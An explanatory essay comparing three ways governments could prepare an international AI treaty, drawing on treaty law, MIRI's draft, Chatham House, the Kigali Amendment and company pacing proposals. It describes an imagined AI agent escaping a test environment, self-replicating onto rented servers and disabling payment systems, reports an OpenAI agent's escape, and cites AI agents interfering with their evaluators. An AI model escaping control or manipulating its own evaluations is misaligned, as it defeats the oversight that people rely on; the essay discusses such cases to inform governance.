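# Shelf-ready drafts, conditional agreements and step-by-step deals: three ways to prepare an AI treaty

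## What the three approaches are and how a treaty takes effect

An AI treaty would be a written agreement between governments, binding under international law, that limits how states and companies build or use advanced AI. Governments have not yet agreed on one that restrains the most capable systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews existing efforts, from the OECD's AI principles of 2019 to the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights of 2024. It notes a common complaint among researchers that many of these efforts rely on voluntary promises or broad principles.

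Some people expect governments to want firmer limits on AI one day, possibly in a hurry, and have proposed three ways to prepare. Officials could write a complete treaty and leave it unsigned until a crisis. They could sign a treaty now but have its main duties begin only when a stated event occurs. Or they could start with small measures, such as hotlines and shared safety tests, and add to them over time.

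In an imagined case from 2027, an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment, copies itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries and starts disabling payment systems. Banks close in Chicago and Shanghai. For the first few hours, nobody is sure whose model it is. By morning, the US and Chinese governments both want to halt the largest AI training runs until someone understands what happened.

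If diplomats had prepared a finished text, the halt, the inspections and the exceptions would already be worded. Neither country would be bound by it yet. The leaders could skip the drafting, but they would still have to decide whether to sign, and either might want to renegotiate a clause.

If the two countries had signed a treaty with a trigger (the event or measurement that starts a duty), they would have agreed to the halt long before the escape. That morning, they would be arguing about whether the escape was the kind of event the treaty names.

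If the two governments had worked in small steps, a duty officer in Washington would call a counterpart in Beijing, and they would have a common format for describing the problem. Neither side would have promised to stop training anything. This is the approach the two governments have started with. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). By mid-November, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

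### Definitions

The approaches differ in what governments have written, signed and made binding before the shock.

A **shelf-ready draft** is a treaty text written in advance for governments to adopt once events make them willing. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), the research institute Chatham House recommends preparing such texts, which it calls "off-the-shelf" frameworks. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, shows what one looks like. Its clauses are worded as obligations ("Each Party shall prohibit and prevent"), so a government could in principle use them directly in a negotiation.

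Under a **conditional agreement**, governments sign now, but their main duties begin only when a stated trigger is met. Scholefield and colleagues propose a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" under which auditors could order a pause if they found a model's risks unacceptable.

The **step-by-step approach** builds agreement through small measures that each take effect at once, such as hotlines, shared tests and incident reports.

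| | Written before the shock | Signed before the shock | Binding before the shock | Left to do that morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf-ready draft | The whole treaty | Nothing | Nothing | Sign it and bring it into effect |
| Conditional agreement | The whole treaty, including the trigger | The whole treaty | The treaty, though its main duties are dormant | Decide whether the event meets the trigger |
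| Step-by-step approach | Several small measures | Those measures, where they need a signature | Some or all of those measures, but no general limit on AI | Negotiate any larger limit |

A government can pursue all three approaches at once, and a hotline would be useful to people about to sign a draft. The approaches are still worth separating because each leaves different work to be done in a crisis.

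### From a draft to a binding treaty

Most of the difficulty lies in signing a treaty and bringing it into effect. The standard rules for this are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. It still accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty.

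A document's legal force depends on whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, and very little on its title. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that international law applies basically the same rules to treaties, conventions, agreements and protocols. Governments often choose the word "declaration" because they do not intend to be legally bound.

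**Negotiation** ends when the states adopt a text. Normally all the states that took part must consent. At an international conference, two-thirds of those present and voting are enough unless they choose another rule. The negotiators then authenticate the text, usually by signing or initialling it, after which no state can change the wording alone.

**Signature** can bind a state at once if the treaty provides for it. More often, a state signs "subject to ratification", which does not amount to consent to be bound, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes in its *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, however, a state that has signed this way must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

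A state **ratifies** a treaty by telling the others that it consents to be bound by it. Many governments need approval at home first. A US president who uses the constitutional treaty procedure needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The state then exchanges its document of ratification with the others or deposits it with whoever keeps the treaty's records.

Even then the treaty may bind nobody, because it becomes legally binding on the states that have accepted it only at its **entry into force**. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has consented is a "contracting State", and it becomes a "party" only when the treaty is in force for it. Article 24 lets the negotiating states choose how and when the treaty enters into force. If they don't, it enters into force only when all of them have consented, so a single state can block it. Drafters of an AI treaty with many negotiating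 states would therefore be unwise to leave out a clause on entry into force.

A treaty can take years to enter into force, and it may never do so. The Vienna Convention itself dates from May 1969 but entered into force in January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, had not yet entered into force when the UN wrote its reference guide. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes START II, a nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 1993 but that never entered into force.

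### Provisional application

Under Article 25, states can apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or they agree to it in some other way.

Despite its name, provisional application creates a legally binding obligation unless the states agree otherwise, according to the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. A state that breaches this obligation is responsible under international law and cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse.

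The Commission's examples show how flexible provisional application is. In 2009 the members of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance, agreed on a rapid-reaction force. Their agreement applied provisionally from the day of signature, except where it conflicted with national law. It would enter fully into force once four members had finished their internal procedures. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 allows a state to declare, when it signs, that it will apply two specific articles straight away. In 1996 the parties to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe applied parts of a new document for a fixed period, from 31 May to 15 December.

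If the draft signed on the imagined morning had a provisional application clause, it could bind both countries that day, with ratification to follow. But unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state can end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. A promise to a foreign government also does not necessarily give a president the power to shut down a private data centre. That power has to come from domestic law, which somebody would also need to have prepared.

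### Where each approach waits

A shelf-ready draft is an unsigned treaty text, and how close it is to signature makes a large difference. A privately written draft has not entered negotiation. It saves governments drafting work, but it is no evidence that any of them would accept the terms. If American and Chinese diplomats had negotiated and initialled a text, most of the bargaining would already be done.

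A conditional agreement, in its fullest form, goes through every stage in advance and is part of a treaty already in force, but its commitments don't apply until the agreed conditions are met. The hard political work therefore comes early, when the danger may still look hypothetical to the senators voting on it.

Under the step-by-step approach, many of the individual measures can take effect sooner through a shorter process. A memorandum of understanding typically needs no ratification. Governments also use an exchange of notes, in which one state sends a proposal and the other agrees by repeating the text back. They do this partly for speed and sometimes to avoid the legislature. The large treaty still has to be made, and if nobody has drafted it, it has not reached even the first stage.

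### Conditions on the treaty and conditions on the duty

A treaty can be conditional in two different ways, which are easy to confuse because both can produce the same headline ("AI pause begins if disaster strikes").

In one design, the treaty enters into force only when a condition is met. For nearly all large treaties, that condition is a set number of ratifications; an agreement to set up a Caribbean climate change centre needed seven. Article 24 does not prevent states from naming an event instead, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control.

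Suppose the United States and China had both ratified such a treaty before the imagined escape. Until the escape, they would be contracting states, not parties. Article 18 would oblige them not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed". A treaty that may wait ten years for an event, or forever, would have trouble meeting that requirement. Its inspectors would also have no mandate yet, unless the states had provisionally applied the part on inspections. The clauses on entry into force apply once the text is adopted, so the states could at least settle in advance who declares the condition met.

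In the other design, the treaty is already in force and only some of its duties are conditional. Article 26 then applies, so the treaty binds the parties and they must perform it in good faith. Inspections, data exchange and regular meetings can run from the first day. The halt on training is a dormant duty, which each state has legally accepted but does not yet have to act on. A government that changes its mind has to withdraw under the applicable rules, and the other parties will see it do so.

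The choice also affects which AI systems the treaty covers. Under Article 28, a treaty does not normally bind a party in relation to acts that took place before it entered into force for that party. If the escape brings the treaty into force, a training run that ended the week before could fall outside it, though the treaty can arguably cover a model still in operation, as a continuing situation. Drafters can solve this by adding a sentence that states whether they intend the treaty to cover earlier acts. A shelf-ready draft needs the same sentence, since governments would sign it after the event that prompted them to act.

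### What a trigger would measure

Most proposals for AI triggers draw on a few technical ideas. One is **training compute**, the amount of calculation a developer uses to build a model from data, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is a rough first filter, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and the chips come from a concentrated supply chain that governments can watch. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for models with "systemic risk". Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals that would begin regulation anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so any fixed threshold goes out of date.

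**Capability evaluations** test what a model can do, such as whether it can break into computer networks or copy itself to other machines. They measure danger more directly than compute does, but the results are harder to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer biology questions correctly but be unable to help a novice build a weapon.

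**AI safety institutes** are government bodies that test advanced models. Some are now called security institutes. By early 2025, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada each had one or a similar body. They are the obvious candidates to supply evidence when governments disagree about a model.

A treaty could therefore use a compute threshold, which a developer crosses by training a large enough model. It could use a capability trigger, which is met when an AI system is shown to be able to do a specified dangerous thing. Or it could use an incident trigger, which is met when a specified harm or loss of control has occurred. California's law SB 53 gives an idea of how legislators word incident triggers. The "critical safety incidents" that it requires companies to report include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained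 system) and events involving loss of control, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. The imagined escape would meet an incident trigger. A test a month earlier showing that the agent could escape would have met a capability trigger before the banks closed.

### Four tests

A government choosing among these approaches would need to compare them on four criteria. **Political feasibility** is whether the states that matter, above all the United States and China, would agree to the necessary steps beforehand. **Speed** is the time between the shock and the first binding limit. **Credibility** is whether states would keep their promise once it became burdensome. **Resistance to gaming and dispute** is whether a company or state could stay just short of a trigger, or deny that anyone had met it. Improving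 an approach on one criterion can weaken it on another. For example, negotiators may find it easier to agree on a vague trigger than a precise one, but much harder to agree later that it has been met.

The first requirement is a fixed core, meaning what the agreement covers and what it does. States have to settle the main obligations, the wording and the means of implementation at the "zero draft" stage, when negotiators first have a full text to work from. They also have to agree in general terms on how to handle compliance. A text that a research group publishes alone doesn't meet this requirement, because no state has agreed to anything in it. Chatham House suggests that officials could explore positions informally at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

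The second requirement is that governments can tailor the text to the crisis that occurs. If an AI agent escaped, they would want rules on halting training and tracing its copies, whereas after an attack with an AI-designed pathogen they would want rules on reporting threats and controlling biological tools. Chatham House therefore recommends a set of modules that governments can choose from, with a procedure for amending the text later.

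Third, the agreement has to be enforceable from the start, which means using established bodies where possible. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, already has crisis arrangements that it could extend to AI-caused shocks. Such a body can also activate its own protocols without waiting for states to conclude a treaty. Red lines that governments have agreed beforehand could determine when it does so.

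Chatham House also advises governments to separate drafting from approval. They could help write the text without promising to sign it, and leave questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty for the approval stage. This makes it much easier to take part, but the hardest clauses, which divide Washington and Beijing today, could still be unfinished when the crisis comes. The time a draft saves therefore depends heavily on how much it leaves for later.

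## Holding a finished text in reserve until a crisis

The case for a shelf-ready draft starts from doubt that the alternatives will work. In March 2026 Chatham House judged binding, enforceable limits on many aspects of AI to be close to impossible, and did not expect better summits or clearer principles to change that. The United States can regulate its own AI companies without an international agreement, so it has no incentive to bind them through one. China cannot accept inspections that reveal its companies' model weights and training methods to outsiders. Many other governments care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. Companies also far outspend regulators. The largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 is $527 billion by industry estimates, while the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act.

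The mood has shifted somewhat since then. In July 2026, over a thousand employees of top AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026). Still, supporting work on the tools is a much weaker commitment than accepting a limit.

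Chatham House thinks a crisis could close that gap, because governments would start to see inaction as worse for them than cooperation. Leaders would have to decide quickly, and the people who usually block agreements would have a harder time stopping one. The opening would be short, because attention moves on and companies and ministries go back to defending their old positions. The historical evidence for this theory is mixed (Chatham House itself counts COVID-19 as a failure), but the argument for drafting depends only on such an opening being reasonably likely.

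On this view, a draft is worth preparing even though the crisis may never come, because it commits nobody and takes little more than the time of some lawyers and diplomats. If the crisis does come, leaders don't have to negotiate from scratch while dealing with it.

### What a usable draft needs

Chatham House sets three requirements. The first is a fixed core that defines what the agreement covers and what it does. States have to settle the main obligations, the wording and the means of implementation at the "zero draft" stage, when negotiators first have a full text to work from. They also have to agree in general terms on how to handle compliance. A research group cannot meet this requirement just by publishing a text. Chatham House suggests that officials could explore positions informally at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

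The second requirement is that governments can tailor the text to the crisis that occurs. After the imagined escape of an AI agent, they would want rules on halting training and tracing the agent's copies, whereas after an attack with an AI-designed pathogen they would want rules on reporting threats and controlling biological tools. Chatham House therefore recommends a set of modules that governments can choose from, along with an amendment procedure.

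Third, somebody has to be able to enforce the agreement from the start, which means using established bodies where possible. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, already has crisis arrangements that it could extend to shocks caused by AI. Such a body can also activate its own protocols without waiting for states to conclude a treaty. It could do so when a red line that governments agreed beforehand is crossed.

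Chatham House also advises governments to separate drafting from approval. They could help write the text without promising to sign it, and leave questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty for the approval stage. This makes it much easier to take part, but the hardest clauses, which divide the United States and China today, could still be unfinished when a crisis comes. The time a draft saves therefore depends heavily on how much its drafters leave for later.

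### MIRI's draft agreement

Researchers have been publishing AI treaty drafts since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* offered text for a moratorium on dangerous AI development. A later draft came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building superintelligence with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. That draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has fifteen articles, with commentary and precedents.

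Article I bans the development of superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the draft limits training in general and the chips developers use for it. Its unit for chips is the H100, an Nvidia AI processor.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
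| Training with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Running a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a monitored facility |

The two kinds of limit support each other. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so a developer with only that many chips would struggle to break the training ban in secret. The ban starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for "systemic risk". DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use when the draft appeared, took roughly four times that much to train.

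The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would act by consensus. A new technical body under the council would track chips from the factory to the data centre, check how their owners use them, and restrict research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train. A party would have five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, parties could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch cyber or military attacks on the facility. A party would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving.

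The draft by Scher and colleagues is a worked-out core, though no government drafted it. Governments could also split it up, and Scher and colleagues expect that in practice its contents would be spread across several agreements. It does worst on Chatham House's third requirement. Many of its procedures follow those of the IAEA and the nuclear arms treaties, but the body that would run them doesn't exist. The text is also unfinished. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and leave much of the detail, including a precise definition of an AI chip, to unwritten annexes.

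MIRI thinks prepared measures will be essential once world leaders mobilise. According to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, its team wrote an earlier version for a world whose leaders have recognised the danger. MIRI's *Summary* notes that a crisis, a near miss, public pressure or a better understanding of AI among policymakers could bring that about. In the meantime, MIRI proposes smaller steps towards the full agreement.

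But Scher and colleagues argue against planning to pause later. Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, they argue, so a government that waits for one may act too late. Once a developer has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which is more invasive. Delay also lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret facilities.

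The draft gets weaker with age. According to Scher and colleagues, on past trends, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a government adopted the text three years after MIRI published it, a developer could use the permitted 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to build what would have required 27 times as much compute at publication. To restore the original level of protection, negotiators would have to cut the cluster limit from sixteen H100s to less than one. The restrictions on efficiency research are meant to prevent this weakening, but they have no effect while the treaty is unsigned. If a shelf-ready draft contains numerical limits, someone therefore has to keep revising them.

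The draft may also address the wrong emergency. After the imagined escape, the two governments could use MIRI's text to halt large training runs. It would help less with the copies already running on rented servers, because its central limits apply to training, and the governments would need another module for those copies.

### Inspectors inside the labs

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, propose a design that depends much less on compute numbers. Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

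Much of the monitoring equipment is already in place. Choussat and Khoja write that most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, and save logs of experiments to keep track of compute. A company could give inspectors read-only access to these systems, and the inspectors could use AI agents to search them for possible violations.

Inspectors with this much access could enforce rules about a project's purpose as well as its size. Choussat and Khoja are most worried about AI systems that design better AI systems with little human involvement. To prevent this, inspectors could check whether the jobs using the most compute were research into making AI more capable. They could limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and forbid agents to start training runs. They could also restrict post-training, the stage at which developers improve a model after its main training, while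 still allowing work on safety or medicine. A ban on agents starting training runs will probably stay useful longer than a FLOP limit.

Choussat and Khoja propose monitoring that gives up most secrecy, so that a slowdown would not have to wait for better technology. The sceptics they are answering assume that countries would accept only monitoring that protects their secrets, and the tools for that are not yet robust enough to resist a determined government.

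Open inspection conflicts with Chatham House's point about what China cannot accept. Choussat and Khoja answer that the secrets are already leaking through staff who change jobs, published research, spies and hackers, so inspection would give away less than it seems. This is only partly convincing, because a government may put up with some theft and still refuse to give its rival a complete view of its best laboratories every day. It might change its mind if it came to fear the other side's AI more than the loss of its own secrets, which is why the proposal makes more sense held in reserve.

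Inspectors would also have to know they had found all the laboratories. Choussat and Khoja propose comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing power each country declares, then checking satellite images and electricity use. Scher and colleagues expect a harder search, involving intelligence agencies, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers, because each side will assume the other is hiding chips.

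Choussat and Khoja offer a design for whole-lab inspection but no treaty clauses. They say that only political will is missing, which may be true of the technology, but their essay leaves open who would choose the inspectors, how the two governments would settle a dispute about a finding, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They cite as a precedent the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases. Scher and colleagues note that the START treaty of 1991, which included inspections, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Supporters of whole-lab inspection therefore have a good reason to start writing the clauses now.

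### The Kigali Amendment

Chatham House's main example of a successful draft is the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. HFCs, used mainly in cooling equipment, don't deplete ozone themselves but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to Chatham House, a complete US-led draft of the amendment was ready years before governments were willing to agree to it, and they could then adopt it relatively quickly.

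The negotiating record is messier. Micronesia and Mauritius made the first proposal in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico followed with their own, according to IGSD (2016), an environmental policy institute. The parties then spent several years arguing about whether to form a group to discuss the subject, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016) recounts. They formed one in November 2015.

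By July 2016 there were four rival drafts, and they differed widely. A technical panel estimated that the North American schedule for developing countries would avoid emissions equivalent to about 76 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. India's would avoid 26 billion and cost the protocol's fund nearly three times as much.

When delegates met in Kigali that October, they still had to decide when developing countries would stop increasing their use of HFCs, and which years to measure later cuts against. They settled on a freeze in 2024 for most of these countries and 2028 for ten others, including India and Saudi Arabia. By Thursday night many delegates had lost hope. An informal group put together the final package on Friday evening. Lawyers drafted the text while delegates were still deciding what it should contain, and the parties first read it through in the early hours of Saturday.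 They removed a chemical from the list, then adopted the amendment at 6:54 a.m. One of the co-chairs joked that the next time parties spent seven years on an amendment, he would allow at least a day to prepare the text.

So the amendment that governments adopted was not a finished text held in reserve. The earlier drafts were still useful, because experts could estimate what each would cost and achieve, and governments had years to learn what the others would oppose. But even with these drafts, the negotiation was long.

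Kigali is much better evidence for using existing institutions. It amended the Montreal Protocol, which already had 197 parties, reporting rules, a committee to handle violations and a fund to help developing countries. AI has no comparable treaty to amend. The Kigali amendment needed 20 ratifications and had them more than a year before it entered into force in January 2019. By July 2026, 173 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing note, and world production and consumption of HFCs had peaked in 2023.

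No sudden disaster prompted the amendment either, so it cannot show how fast governments would adopt a text after one. Governments were responding to a slow problem and to a target they had set the year before. More than 40 ministers attended, so negotiators could no longer stall by saying they had to consult their capitals. The same may hold in a crisis, since an AI emergency would probably bring ministers to the talks too.

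### Preparing for a crisis and waiting for one

Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, were both involved in the UN's advisory body on AI. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue that governments should act well before a crisis. If the world waits for the first one to build serious international governance, they write, "we will already have failed". They also argue that building guardrails before a disaster is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage.

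Their alternative is an international AI agency. It would maintain a shared body of evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments that lack expertise. A coalition of willing states could start it without waiting for the United States and China.

Chatham House fairly replies that preparing for a crisis is different from hoping for one. It calls its approach "explicitly second-best" and would prefer governments to agree before a crisis. The two plans are also compatible, because an agency with common testing standards and working contacts in many governments is the sort of established body that a draft would need when a crisis came.

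This reply does not fully answer the objection. A minister under pressure to act could point to the finished draft as evidence of progress and put off measures that would take effect now. More seriously, the first big crisis may be irreversible. A shelf-ready draft helps only if the crisis is bad enough to move governments and mild enough to leave them able to respond. People who expect several frightening but survivable accidents will see a lot of value in drafting, while those who expect little warning, as MIRI does, have more reason to want limits in force beforehand.

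### Reopening the text

Until governments sign, any of them can also reopen any clause. This happened in Kigali as late as the final morning, even though the governments had worked together under the same treaty for decades. Russia proposed making contributions to the fund voluntary for work on HFCs. The EU objected that many countries had agreed to the amendment on condition that the money would be available, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. Russia gave way in return for having its concerns recorded.

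An AI draft would contain many terms that the parties could want to renegotiate. The compute limits would be out of date. Other powerful states might not accept a council of two. MIRI's preamble describes the parties as alarmed that superintelligence would kill everyone, and a government dealing with a banking collapse might not want to sign that. The crisis would also change each side's bargaining position. If it hurt one country much more than the other, the less affected one could demand better terms.

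Reopening five clauses is still quicker than writing fifty. Governments can also reduce the number in advance if they revise the figures every year and initial the sections they agree on. For the rest, they could write two or three alternative wordings, so that leaders would at least know the options. None of this would oblige anyone to sign. Chatham House accepts that whether governments use a draft will still depend on their political will at the time.

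## Signing now, with duties that begin when a trigger is met

Governments that sign early have much less room to reopen the text, because no party can change a clause alone once a treaty is in force. On the day of the imagined escape, officials would be arguing about evidence, such as whose model it was and whether anyone still controlled the copies, which is less work than deciding from scratch what to do.

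The bigger advantage is that the duties begin later, so governments that disagree about the risk can still sign. Suppose one minister thinks AI systems will be able to evade all human control within two years, and another thinks they never will. They will not agree on a ban today, but both could promise to halt training if tests show a system getting close, because the first expects the promise to matter soon and the second expects never to have to halt. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US foreign-policy institute, makes this argument about promises by AI companies, suggesting that doubters would expect to do little more than run some tests.

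A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post applies the idea to the United States and China. Each may refuse to limit its own companies for fear of helping the other, and a treaty that binds both would remove that fear. The two governments also don't have to agree on when dangerous AI will arrive, because the limits begin only when it gets close.

A dormant duty also gives people a reason to prepare. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a company that knows which ability will trigger new safeguards can estimate when it will reach that ability and hire the staff to have the safeguards ready. Governments could likewise use ratification to pass the domestic laws that a halt would need. Chatham House recommends giving national authorities crisis powers with "pre-defined trigger conditions", subject to democratic accountability.

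These arguments are persuasive to people who doubt the danger and to people who fear it, but much less so to a government that thinks powerful AI is close and wants to get there first. That government would be promising to stop soon, just before it reached its goal. If officials in Washington or Beijing think this way, deferring the duties will not persuade them to sign.

### From company promises to a treaty

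The idea began with companies. The Carnegie Endowment defines an if-then commitment as a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

In its worked example, the "if" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model, or even keep it.

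By mid-2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed policies of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would write one. Under its policy, OpenAI scored models from "low" to "critical" on several risks. It would not release a model that still scored above "medium" after safeguards, and it would stop developing one that scored above "high". Google DeepMind's policy listed dangerous capabilities but left the company to choose the safeguards case by case. The companies had written these promises themselves and could revise them, as all three later did.

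### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed putting a similar promise into a treaty. It would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and they think it would need both the United States and China to be effective. It would work like this:

1. AI safety institutes set a compute threshold and revise it over time. They can add other measures if compute proves too crude. The proposal gives no number.
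2. Cloud companies check who their customers are and report how much compute each one uses, which helps authorities see who is crossing the threshold.
3. Developers above the threshold undergo audits. Public testers examine the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors can check the company's security and how it manages risk.
4. The institutes judge the results. They can also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below a stated level. For comparison, the US nuclear regulator's goal for reactors is less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to the core.
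5. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, governments must make sure that development pauses.

Scholefield and colleagues say the network of institutes would have the authority to pause development, but their detailed provisions leave enforcement to governments. The institutes would make the finding, and the American or Chinese government would then have to act against one of its own companies.

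The proposal is also unclear about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, which is probably the most common case. It says the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the next sentence says governments pause the model if the institutes determine that it does. A model that nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous fails the first standard but would not be paused under the second. The UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so almost any large model might have to be paused under the first standard.

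Another problem is whose tests count. An institute may get deep access only to models built in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. The United States would have to rely on Chinese tests of Chinese models, and vice versa. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, though five Chinese organisations did similar work between them. The South China Morning Post article criticised the international network for leaving China out.

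Most of the treaty would not be dormant at all.

| When it could start | Measures |
|---|---|
| Now, under national law | Security and governance audits, customer checks and reporting by cloud companies, incident reporting |
| When the treaty enters into force | The compute threshold, model audits, tracking of AI chips, inspections |
| When the institutes find an unacceptable risk | The pause |

Doubters would therefore accept a larger burden than the simple version of the argument suggests, because auditors would work inside their largest companies from the first day. In return, the institutes would have practised on ordinary models before having to make a decision that could cost a company billions.

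### Wagman's early-warning indicators

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that both countries should stop trying to agree on how fast AI should move and instead "negotiate when to brake". The two governments disagree about surveillance, censorship and military use, but neither gains from losing control of an AI system, or from one that helps someone cause a biological or cyber catastrophe.

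Wagman would not wait for such a system to exist. The two sides would agree on early-warning indicators, which could include:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their own evaluations
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute
- development practices that make it much harder for humans to see what autonomous systems are doing.

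If the indicators showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development before anyone reached that capability. She considers perfect verification impossible, so the aim is to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the rational choice.

Wagman improves on the 2025 treaty by looking for signs of danger across the whole field, whereas the institutes in that treaty would judge one model at a time. Two of the indicators cover how developers behave, which a test of a finished model could miss. But words like "rapid", "sharp" and "unusual" would need to be defined with numbers before anyone could apply them, and most of the negotiation would be about choosing those numbers.

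The other difficulty is that some of these developments have already begun. In November 2026, the evaluation nonprofit METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Wagman herself cites a case in which AI agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. If negotiators took two years to agree on a threshold for either indicator, the world might have passed it by the time they signed. The duty would then begin at once, without the delay that made the deal attractive.

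### Staged limits and waiting periods

On 30 November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each published a scheme with a similar structure. Treaty drafters could draw on both schemes, though neither is a treaty.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a lab must show it has enough safeguards to pass each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

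Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Their company, OpenAI, stopped training and testing its strongest models for a while in September, after one of its agents had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI said it did so "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind.

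In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out five principles for legislation and rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". One is a speed limit, under which a company that trained a much stronger model would wait before using it to help build the next one. The Straits Times reports that the suggested wait is 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic is adopting a 14-day wait as an experiment. Another principle is closer to a conventional capability trigger. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the plan, thresholds would block the training or release of models whose safety and security had not kept up with their abilities.

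The waiting period has some advantages as a conditional duty. To trigger it, someone only has to find that a model is much more capable than the last one, not that it is dangerous. The duty would apply regularly, so companies and regulators would get used to it, and it would end on a fixed date without a vote.

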